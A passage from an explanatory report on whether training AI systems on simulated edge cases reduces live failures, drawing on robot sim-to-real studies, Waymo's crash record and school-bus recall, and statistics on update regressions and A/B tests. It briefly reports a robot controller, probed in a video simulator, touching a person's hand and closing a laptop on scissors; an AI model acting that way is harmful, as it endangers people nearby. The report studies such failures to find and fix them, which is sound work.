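| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, the robot succeeded in 64 of 100 trials with the first controller and 90 of 100 with the second, a difference far too large to be chance. Nobody was attacking the robot in these tests, so practice against artificial disturbances helped it handle natural ones. However, the second controller started from an already trained one, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether both had the same total training.

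*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the original claim. A robot arm had to insert a plug into a socket. The researchers' program bent a digital model of the plug in various ways, ran the controller on each version in simulation, kept the shapes that caused the most failures and altered them further. The researchers then retrained the controller in simulation on one of the bad shapes together with the original plug. They also 3D-printed two bad shapes and ran 40 physical trials with each.

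| Plug | Simulation, before → after | Physical robot, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First bad shape | 25.0% → 87.8% | 22.5% → 90.0% |
| Original plug, same controller | 96% → 87.5% | 90.0% → 85.0% |
| Second bad shape | 45.0% → 93.8% | 55.0% → 82.5% |
| Original plug, same controller | 96% → 96.0% | 90.0% → 95.0% |

The transfer ratio is 67.5 ÷ 62.8, or about 1.07, for the first shape and 27.5 ÷ 48.8, or about 0.56, for the second. Both ratios are uncertain because forty trials is a small sample, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. But both gains are clearly above zero.

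This experiment tests all four steps the claim depends on: the failure was real, training removed it in simulation, the fix carried over to the physical robot, and the controller still handled the original plug. The last step is the least certain. Goel and colleagues report no loss on the original plug, but the controller retrained on the first shape did 8.5 points worse with that plug in simulation. The 5-point drop on the physical robot was a difference of two trials out of 40.

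They also tested each retrained controller only on the original shape and the shape it had practised with. Testing it on another bent plug would have shown whether it had learned to handle bent plugs in general.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, started from failures on a real robot arm instead. A language model identified the cause of each failure from video, software rebuilt the scene in simulation, and the researchers trained the controller on variations of that scene. They compared this with the same training on broadly randomised scenes, and with an hour of collecting human demonstrations of the difficult cases. Each figure below comes from 80 physical trials, 20 on each of four tasks.

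| Training | Ordinary conditions | Conditions that had caused failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (original controller) | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| Human demonstrations | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| Simulation, broad variation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Simulation, centred on failures | 93.8% | 90.0% |

The two simulated methods differed only in the scenes they used, so the 12.5-point difference between them measures the benefit of targeting failures. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But broad variation alone produced 51 of the 64 points gained on the difficult conditions. Without that comparison, a developer might have credited all 64 points to targeting failures.

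Reinforcement learning alone on the rebuilt scenes raised success on the difficult conditions to only 32.5%, because the original controller succeeded there so rarely that it had few good attempts to learn from. Imitating successful simulated demonstrations raised success to 83.8%, and adding reinforcement learning brought it to 90%. Language agents can also have too few successes to learn from. If every attempt at an edge case fails and earns a reward of 0, GRPO gives every attempt the same advantage, and the agent learns nothing from them.

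### Measuring whether simulation ranks controllers correctly

A developer with several controllers also wants to know whether the best one in simulation is the best in reality. Robotics researchers commonly run the same controllers in both and calculate the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are controller i's success rates in simulation and reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between controller i's two ranks and n is the number of controllers, then

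ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Neither measure directly shows how serious a mistake would be. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation. Each controller's score is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any controller that simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, or 0 if there are none. The measure is the average of these scores, and lower is better.

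Suppose a developer tests four controllers in reality and in two simulators:

| Controller | Reality | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| D | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0.025 | 0.15 |

Each simulator swaps two neighbours in the ranking, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8 for both. Simulator X swaps B and C, which differ by only 5 points in reality, so its rank violation is (0 + 5 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2.5 points, or 0.025. Simulator Y swaps C and D, which differ by 30 points, so its rank violation is (0 + 0 + 30 + 30) ÷ 4 = 15 points, or 0.15. A developer who used simulator Y to choose between C and D would pick a controller that is 30 points worse in reality.

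A low rank violation can also be misleading. If all four controllers succeeded between 50% and 55% of the time in reality, even a completely wrong order couldn't score above 0.05. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that similar real success rates also make the Pearson correlation unstable.

Four controllers, like Nubank's four versions, are also too few to establish a ranking. *H2RBench* (2026) addresses this by pooling results for four methods on several tasks into 16 points. This makes the correlation steadier, but it can then be high partly because some tasks are harder than others both in simulation and on real robots, and that doesn't help anyone choose a controller.

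### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), an early study, shows that simulation can be badly misleading. The researchers trained nine navigation agents in a simulator called Habitat, then tested them in a real room and in a 3D scan of it. In both settings, each agent attempted five routes three times in each of three obstacle arrangements, for a total of 405 physical runs and 405 simulated ones.

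In simulation, eight of the nine agents succeeded almost every time, but their success on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. One cause was that agents in Habitat slid along walls when they hit them, and they had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall.

Kadian and colleagues then tried different simulator settings without changing the agents. Turning off sliding raised the correlation for success to 0.84. On a score that also rewards short routes, the number of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. They chose the best settings using the same nine agents and the same room, which inflates the new correlation. But the physical cause is obvious, so much of the improvement is probably real.

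The better simulator for testing wasn't always the better one for training. Among agents that navigated with an ordinary colour camera, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61 on the real robot, while those trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44. Among agents with depth cameras, the best had trained without sliding. The training simulators also differed in motor noise, so these results don't isolate the effect of sliding, but they are a reason not to assume that a simulator that predicts real performance well is also good for training.

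By 2024, researchers were testing robot arms that handle objects. The paper that introduced rank violation also introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for testing controllers trained on real robots. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER sometimes matched reality well, but one newer controller did very badly at putting a toy aubergine in a sink in simulation and very well at the real task. A simulator that is accurate for the controllers its designers checked can therefore still be wrong about a later one.

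### Scanned rooms and generated video

Newer simulators copy real scenes more closely. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a short video of a scene into a 3D simulation with less than 20 minutes of human work. The researchers tested four controllers in six scenes, running each controller 20 times physically and 50 times in simulation per scene, for a total of 480 physical runs. The average correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.9 in the first version of the paper and 0.83 in a later one. Because the same four controllers appear in every scene, the six scenes aren't six independent tests of the ranking.

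To get these results, the researchers had to give each controller some extra training on simulated images. Without it, small visual differences such as missing shadows made the correlation too low to rank the controllers accurately. Too much of this training also lowered the correlation. Nearly all the controllers scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular older benchmark, even though some performed well on the real robot and others performed poorly.

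Google DeepMind replaced the physics simulator with a model that generates video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted the company's Veo model to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after each movement. They checked its predictions for eight controllers and five tasks against more than 1,600 physical trials. The video model ranked the controllers accurately in familiar scenes, though it underestimated how often they succeeded. For the best controller, they also compared the effects of new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar objects. Predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06, but these figures rest on only a few data points.

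The researchers also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the laptop on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. They don't report how many simulated hazards they tried to recreate, and they didn't retrain the robot on these hazards.

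Other recent papers report widely varying correlations, partly because they compare different things. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results with 752 physical attempts to pick up objects, and *X2Real* (2026) compares one controller's results on different tasks.

| Source | What the points represent | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces* | Controllers picking up objects | 0.96 |
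| Jain and colleagues | Four controllers, averaged over six scenes | 0.9 |
| Choromanski and colleagues | One controller in scenes with different changes | 0.86 |
| Yu and colleagues | Eight tasks, each with three amounts of training data | 0.76 |
| *X2Real* | One controller on all tasks | 0.74 |

Only the top two rows directly measure how well simulation compares different controllers. Even when scores match closely, a robot may behave differently in simulation and in reality. In *X2Real*, a controller put a spoon in a bowl in 80% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones, but did it in a different way. A developer looking for failures to train on needs both the score and the behaviour to match.

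*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) finds that models that generate video to predict the results of a robot's actions tend to show success when the actions should fail. Training such a model on more failures helped, especially failures made by replaying a successful run and changing the robot's actions partway through. But its predictions were still too optimistic in 46.9% of the test cases. A search for failures in such a simulator would miss many of them, and a robot trained in it could be rewarded for actions that don't work.

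### Physical objects and people

These experiments have clearer results than most tests of chat assistants because researchers can repeat them and agree on what counts as a failure. Goel and colleagues could give the robot the same bent plug 40 times before retraining and 40 times after, and see each time whether the plug went into the socket. In the τ-bench study, by contrast, participants and the benchmark often disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded.

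Researchers can also measure how realistic a physical disturbance is. Shi and colleagues compared their 3° limit with the robot's actual errors, but there is no similar scale for how unusual a customer's message is. A customer may also answer differently when an agent asks a new question, whereas a plug keeps its shape whatever movement the robot learns. A simulator can calculate much of a rigid object's motion from known physical laws, but it has to predict a customer's next message from patterns in what other people have written.

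Some robot tests involve people. In *HyperSim* (2026), a person suddenly moved the object that a robot arm was reaching for. Controllers trained on deliberately difficult simulated movements succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained without them. But the person only disturbed the task physically, so the robot didn't have to work out what the person wanted or respond to a misunderstanding.

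Researchers also chose the conditions for the physical trials. Goel and colleagues show that retraining can fix a robot's trouble with a particular bent plug, but they don't show how often a robot in real use would encounter one. If such plugs are rare, slightly worse performance on ordinary ones could outweigh the fix, as with the bank's duplicate cards.

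## Driverless cars: simulated rare events and the road record

Driverless cars have a long record of everyday use, unlike the robots in these experiments. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and they have covered billions more in simulation.

### From a near miss to a simulated scenario

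Suppose a driverless car slows for a stopped school bus, then drives past while children are getting off. A developer can use the recording like this:

1. Rebuild the scene in a simulator and check that the current software makes the same mistake there.
2. Vary the scene. Five distances, four speeds, three lane positions and two kinds of light already give 120 versions.
3. Retrain the software on some of these versions, or change the rule that caused the mistake.
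4. Run the old and new software on versions kept out of training.
5. Run the new software in ordinary traffic to look for regressions, such as stopping for every parked bus.

For a hazard that nobody has recorded, the developer has to invent the first scene, and can't check it against a real event.

To test new driving software on a recorded drive, a simulator has to do more than replay the recording. If the software brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the car behind will drive straight through it unless the simulator makes that car react. The camera images also have to change to match the braking car's new position. Developers call a simulation closed-loop when the surroundings respond to the car. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which introduces a closed-loop simulator, explains that simulators reconstructed from recordings struggle with new or fast-changing scenes.

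Waymo (2026) describes a "World Model" that generates rare driving scenes, such as a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can control a scene by sending the car along a different route from the recorded one, rearranging the road, signals and other traffic, or describing a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

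Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company uses simulation for both training and testing, with smaller, more efficient versions of its simulators for large numbers of runs. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the worlds generated with Genie 3 are for training on edge cases. But Waymo's announcement of these simulations gives no road results, and it's hard to see how anyone could check whether simulated lidar data for a tornado is accurate.

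### Gains measured in simulation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), an earlier Waymo-led study, compared two ways of training driving software on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. One version only imitated human drivers, while the other also used reinforcement learning with simple rewards for driving safely. In simulated tests on the most difficult scenarios, the second version failed 38% less often. This doesn't show how much practising on rare events helps on the road, because the study compared training methods and measured the difference in simulation.

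Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not very surprising, because software that drives normally won't repeat a drunk driver's mistake. The second is more impressive, though it also comes from simulation.

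Cars may also fail to handle a hazard that their developer can simulate. The simulated scenes Waymo showed in February 2026 included a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In May, the company filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), isn't evidence that training on simulated floods fails, because it concerns faster roads rather than cul-de-sacs and Waymo may not have trained on floods by then. But a developer who trained cars only on flooded cul-de-sacs could easily miss the problem.

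### Waymo's crash record

On the road, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The table shows crashes per million miles for its driverless cars up to June 2026 and for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
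| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The rates come from Waymo. The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes (about 3, 80 and 183), with the human rates taken as exact, so they leave out uncertainty about how many crashes people fail to report. For the injury comparison, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

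Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and leaves out freeways. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and the most recent paper covered 56.7 million miles.

The size of the reduction varies by type of crash. These are the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, next to Waymo's:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
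|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of those the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed crash reports from all the companies that run driverless cars in the United States. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Among human drivers, the two are equally common.

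An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation, found a smaller but still large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By their count, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven little there.

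Some of the reduction in injuries occurs because driverless taxis are empty on the way to a customer, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. For driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. But Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries.

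### Why the record can't be credited to simulation

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on these streets. It is very weak evidence about whether training on simulated edge cases helps, because it compares the cars with people, not with the same software trained without those cases. Some human drivers are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Software has none of these problems, so it might crash much less often even if it had never trained on a rare event.

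Waymo's cars also have sensors on all sides, a separate system that checks each planned movement, and remote staff who respond when a car requests guidance. Waymo also trained the software on a great deal of real driving. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

Waymo can also avoid a hazard instead of learning to handle it. In another 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo's cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. The restriction should reduce such failures immediately, even if the cars drive no better.

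Comparing software versions would help, but Waymo's published rates combine all of them. The company says that splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain.

### A regression at school buses

Driverless cars can also start failing in a new way while keeping a good crash record. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began illegally driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. None of the incidents Waymo had identified by December led to a collision, so they did not raise its crash rates.

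Waymo described the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature meant to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

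Two features that each seem reasonable together caused this regression. Testing the new predictions in ordinary traffic might have shown only an improvement. To catch the fault in simulation, Waymo would have needed a scene with a stopped school bus in which the car could decide that it was in the way.

The first sign came instead from the road on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it, which Waymo's monitoring detected. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such passes were becoming more common and traced the cause. That month, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a pass in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

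Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it made other changes to how the cars behave around these buses.

### The passes that followed

The Austin school district had documented 19 passes by late November. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. But Waymo didn't finish the update until 17 November, so some or all of those five cars may still have had the old software.

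Later cases of Waymo cars passing school buses are harder to explain this way. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports another case after Waymo told the Austin school district on 17 November that it had fixed the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, but the company refused.

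Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The formal filing on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. The recall didn't bring a new fix, because every car already had the November software. Any illegal school bus pass after the recall is therefore further evidence of how well the November update works, unless Waymo changed the software again in the meantime.

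The best-documented of these happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

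The car acted correctly at first, and the mistake that followed looks quite different from the one Waymo fixed in November. The NTSB hasn't determined the cause. If the remote assistant's answer was to blame, software trained to wait in thousands of simulated scenes could still have failed here. A simulator would reveal this problem only if its simulated assistants sometimes gave wrong answers.

Some of the earliest passes may have had causes other than the faulty release. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports 20 passes since the first week of classes in August, but most cars didn't get the release until mid-September. Any passes in August either involved the first cars to get it or had another cause.

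### What regulators have found since

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. It mentions six passes recorded by schools in Atlanta, in addition to Austin's 19.

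Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA hasn't published how many incidents it counted. At least 14 of the 19 passes in Austin came before the update began. If NHTSA counted all of these, at least 15 incidents must have come after the update to make up a majority.

The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose there were 20 passes in those two months and 30 in the next eight months of school. Then 60% of the passes would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 4. Schools and reporters were probably also watching more closely after the fix, which would raise the later count.

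Waymo says that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and an illegal pass leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues one. If the passes did stop in March, the reason could be a later software update or better instructions for remote assistants rather than the November fix.

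Waymo also said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. That may well be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in January. But judging whether the update worked requires comparing the cars' behavior before and after it, and ideally also before the August release.

### How Waymo tested the fix

In the recall filing, Waymo says only that the update followed "successful validation". It doesn't explain whether it recreated the passes in simulation, drove the new software past real buses or did both, or whether its engineers retrained the software or changed a rule. It also doesn't give the number of test scenes or the failure rate before or after the change.

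The episode is therefore good evidence that a fix can pass a developer's own tests without ending the failure on the road. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether there was any simulated training, so the episode isn't evidence that such training failed to carry over. Waymo could settle much of this by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met before and after the update, how many they passed illegally, and how both versions of the software did in simulation.

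## How to measure whether live regressions fell

To tell whether edge-case training reduced live failures, a developer needs counts of those failures from before and after the training. Waymo hasn't published such counts for its school bus update. The developer also needs a second agent that differs only in the training, and usually far more sessions than it would expect.

### What to count

Four quantities matter:

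- The negative flip rate is the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
- The net failure rate is the share of cases the new version gets wrong, whatever the old one did.
- Severity is how much harm a failure does. A duplicate card is a nuisance, while a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover.
- Time to detection runs from the first live regression to the moment the developer notices.

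Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the first of these for image classifiers:

negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all cases)

A positive flip is the reverse, a case that the update fixes. The two are connected to the net rate by

change in net failure rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

so the net rate can stay the same while many individual cases change. Yan and colleagues give an example with two copies of one image classifier, which differed only in the random numbers they started training from. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements went each way, replacing one copy with the other would cause new mistakes on 5.2% of images and fix 5.2%, and the failure rate wouldn't move.

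*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. The result is the share of the new model's errors that the old model would have avoided. For the two classifiers, this is 5.2 ÷ 21.7, or 24%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide negative flips by the cases the old model got right, which gives 5.2 ÷ 78.3, or 6.6%. A published figure is hard to interpret unless the developer says which denominator it used.

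### Negative flips in language models

Sheng and Lu found negative flips in real updates of small open models. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On a set of basic programming problems, the new model in each update they tested failed between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old model had solved.

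They also tested signals that might predict which cases would flip, such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No single signal worked best across tasks and updates, so a developer can't rely on one warning sign and has to run both versions on the same cases.

Each version needs more than one run per case, because agents behave somewhat randomly. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every case, and an update changes nothing. Comparing one old run with one new run would still show a negative flip, where the old version succeeds and the new one fails, in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1).

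In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. He called a change reliable if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, which here meant at least two answers in ten.

| Update | Accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 37.0% → 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 44.9% → 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

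The net gains were small because much larger gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law, so a law firm that upgraded Qwen because of its higher average could have ended up with a worse model for legal work.

The two-answer threshold is lenient, since a model's score on a question it gets right half the time can easily vary by that much by chance. But most of the changes were much bigger, with a median of five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. When Cacioli compared single runs of the two Llama models instead, the comparison missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did find weren't reliable.

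The number of regressions also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8% of judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A developer should therefore count regressions using the same prompt and tools as the live agent.

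### A successful fix that causes more failures

Suppose edge cases make up 2% of an agent's traffic. Training cuts the failure rate on them from 30% to 10%, but the failure rate on ordinary cases rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. In 100,000 sessions:

| Kind of case | Sessions | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 200 (10%) |
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 1,960 (2.0%) | 2,450 (2.5%) |
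| All | 100,000 | 2,560 (2.56%) | 2,650 (2.65%) |

The training removed two thirds of the edge-case failures, but users as a whole are slightly worse off. A developer who tested only edge cases would report a large improvement and miss the overall decline.

The conclusion is sensitive to the mix of traffic. If edge cases made up 2.5% of sessions instead of 2%, the same update would slightly reduce total failures. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of how common edge cases are in live use. The simulator can't provide this estimate because the developer decides how many edge cases it generates.

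Whether the update helps also depends on how severe the failures are. It prevents 400 edge-case failures and adds 490 ordinary ones, so it does more good than harm if an edge-case failure is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as an ordinary one (490 ÷ 400). This could easily be true for an agent that handles payments. The developer should choose the severity weights before seeing the results, because otherwise it can usually find weights that make the update look good.

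### Why an A/B test can't count negative flips

In a live A/B test, each user gets only one version. If the new agent fails someone, nobody can observe whether the old one would have helped. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows that even an unlimited amount of A/B data generally can't reveal the share of people a change harms. It can only set limits:

lowest possible share = new failure rate − old failure rate (or 0 if this is negative)

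highest possible share = the smaller of the old success rate and the new failure rate

With overall failure rates of 2.56% and 2.65%, the negative flip rate in the example could be anywhere from 0.09% to 2.65%. Kallus also shows that dividing users into groups can narrow the range. Applying the limits separately to edge and ordinary cases, then combining them by their share of traffic, raises the minimum to 0.49% but leaves the maximum at 2.65%. So the new agent must have failed in at least 490 of the 100,000 sessions where the old agent would have succeeded.

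Replaying recorded requests with both versions fills part of this gap, because the developer sees two results for the same case. But a replay like OpenAI's covers only the next reply. A developer could use replay to find individual regressions and a live test to measure their combined effect.

### How many sessions a test needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates:

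n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of sessions in each arm (group of users), and p₁ and p₂ are the two arms' failure rates. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. At the usual 5%, it is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. At 80% power, it is 0.84. With these two values, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

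To detect a fall in failures from 1.0% to 0.8%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 35,000

If failures are ten times rarer, the same relative improvement takes about ten times as many sessions:

| Change to detect | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|
| 1.0% to 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.08% | 350,000 |
| Central example, edge cases: 30% to 10% | 3,000 |
| Central example, ordinary cases: 2.0% to 2.5% | 14,000 |
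| Central example, all cases: 2.56% to 2.65% | 490,000 |

The last three rows show how a properly run live test can still mislead. About 3,000 sessions per arm would include some 60 edge cases, enough to confirm the large improvement on them, but would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the regression on ordinary cases. A developer who stopped there would probably conclude that the fix worked and nothing else changed. Measuring the overall effect would take nearly half a million sessions per arm.

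These figures assume that every session is independent and that the developer recognises every failure. Sessions from the same user tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information. Naqvi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of sessions per user and ICC measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 to 1. With five sessions each and an ICC of 0.1, the 35,000 sessions become 49,000.

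An imperfect grader can increase the number of sessions needed even more. If a language model catches 90% of real failures but also flags 1% of good sessions, a true fall in the failure rate from 1.0% to 0.8% appears as a fall in the share of sessions flagged from 1.89% to 1.71%. Detecting that fall takes about 88,000 sessions per arm. More than half of the flagged sessions would be good.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts these methods to testing agents before release and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. A test that finds no significant decline counts as a pass only if it was large enough to detect one. This rule is useful because people can easily mistake a small test that finds no regression for evidence that there is none.

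Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if every run is a complex task on a leading model. He reduces the cost with sequential testing, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once it crosses a limit chosen in advance. A developer who instead keeps checking an ordinary test and stops at the first significant result will report too many differences that aren't real.

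### Harms too rare for a live comparison

For the rarest and most serious failures, even showing that the rate is acceptably low takes an enormous amount of use. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would need to travel without a death to show they are at least as safe as human drivers.

American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a chance F of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, this chance must be no more than 5%:

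(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

When F is small, n is approximately 3 ÷ F, because ln(1 − F) is very close to −F and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the same "rule of three" for drug trials: if none of n patients has a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. To show that payments to the wrong person happen less than once in a million sessions, a bank would need about three million sessions without one.

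Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated is needed to show that a fatality rate is below a limit. But their calculation assumes no deaths and a constant failure rate, and Waymo has changed its software many times. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

Deaths caused by AI agents are too rare for an A/B test to show whether training reduced them. Developers have to count less serious events that happen more often, such as hard braking or a payment that a user cancels in time. These counts are useful only if they rise and fall with serious harm, which is hard to check because so few serious harms are on record.

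### An experiment with four arms

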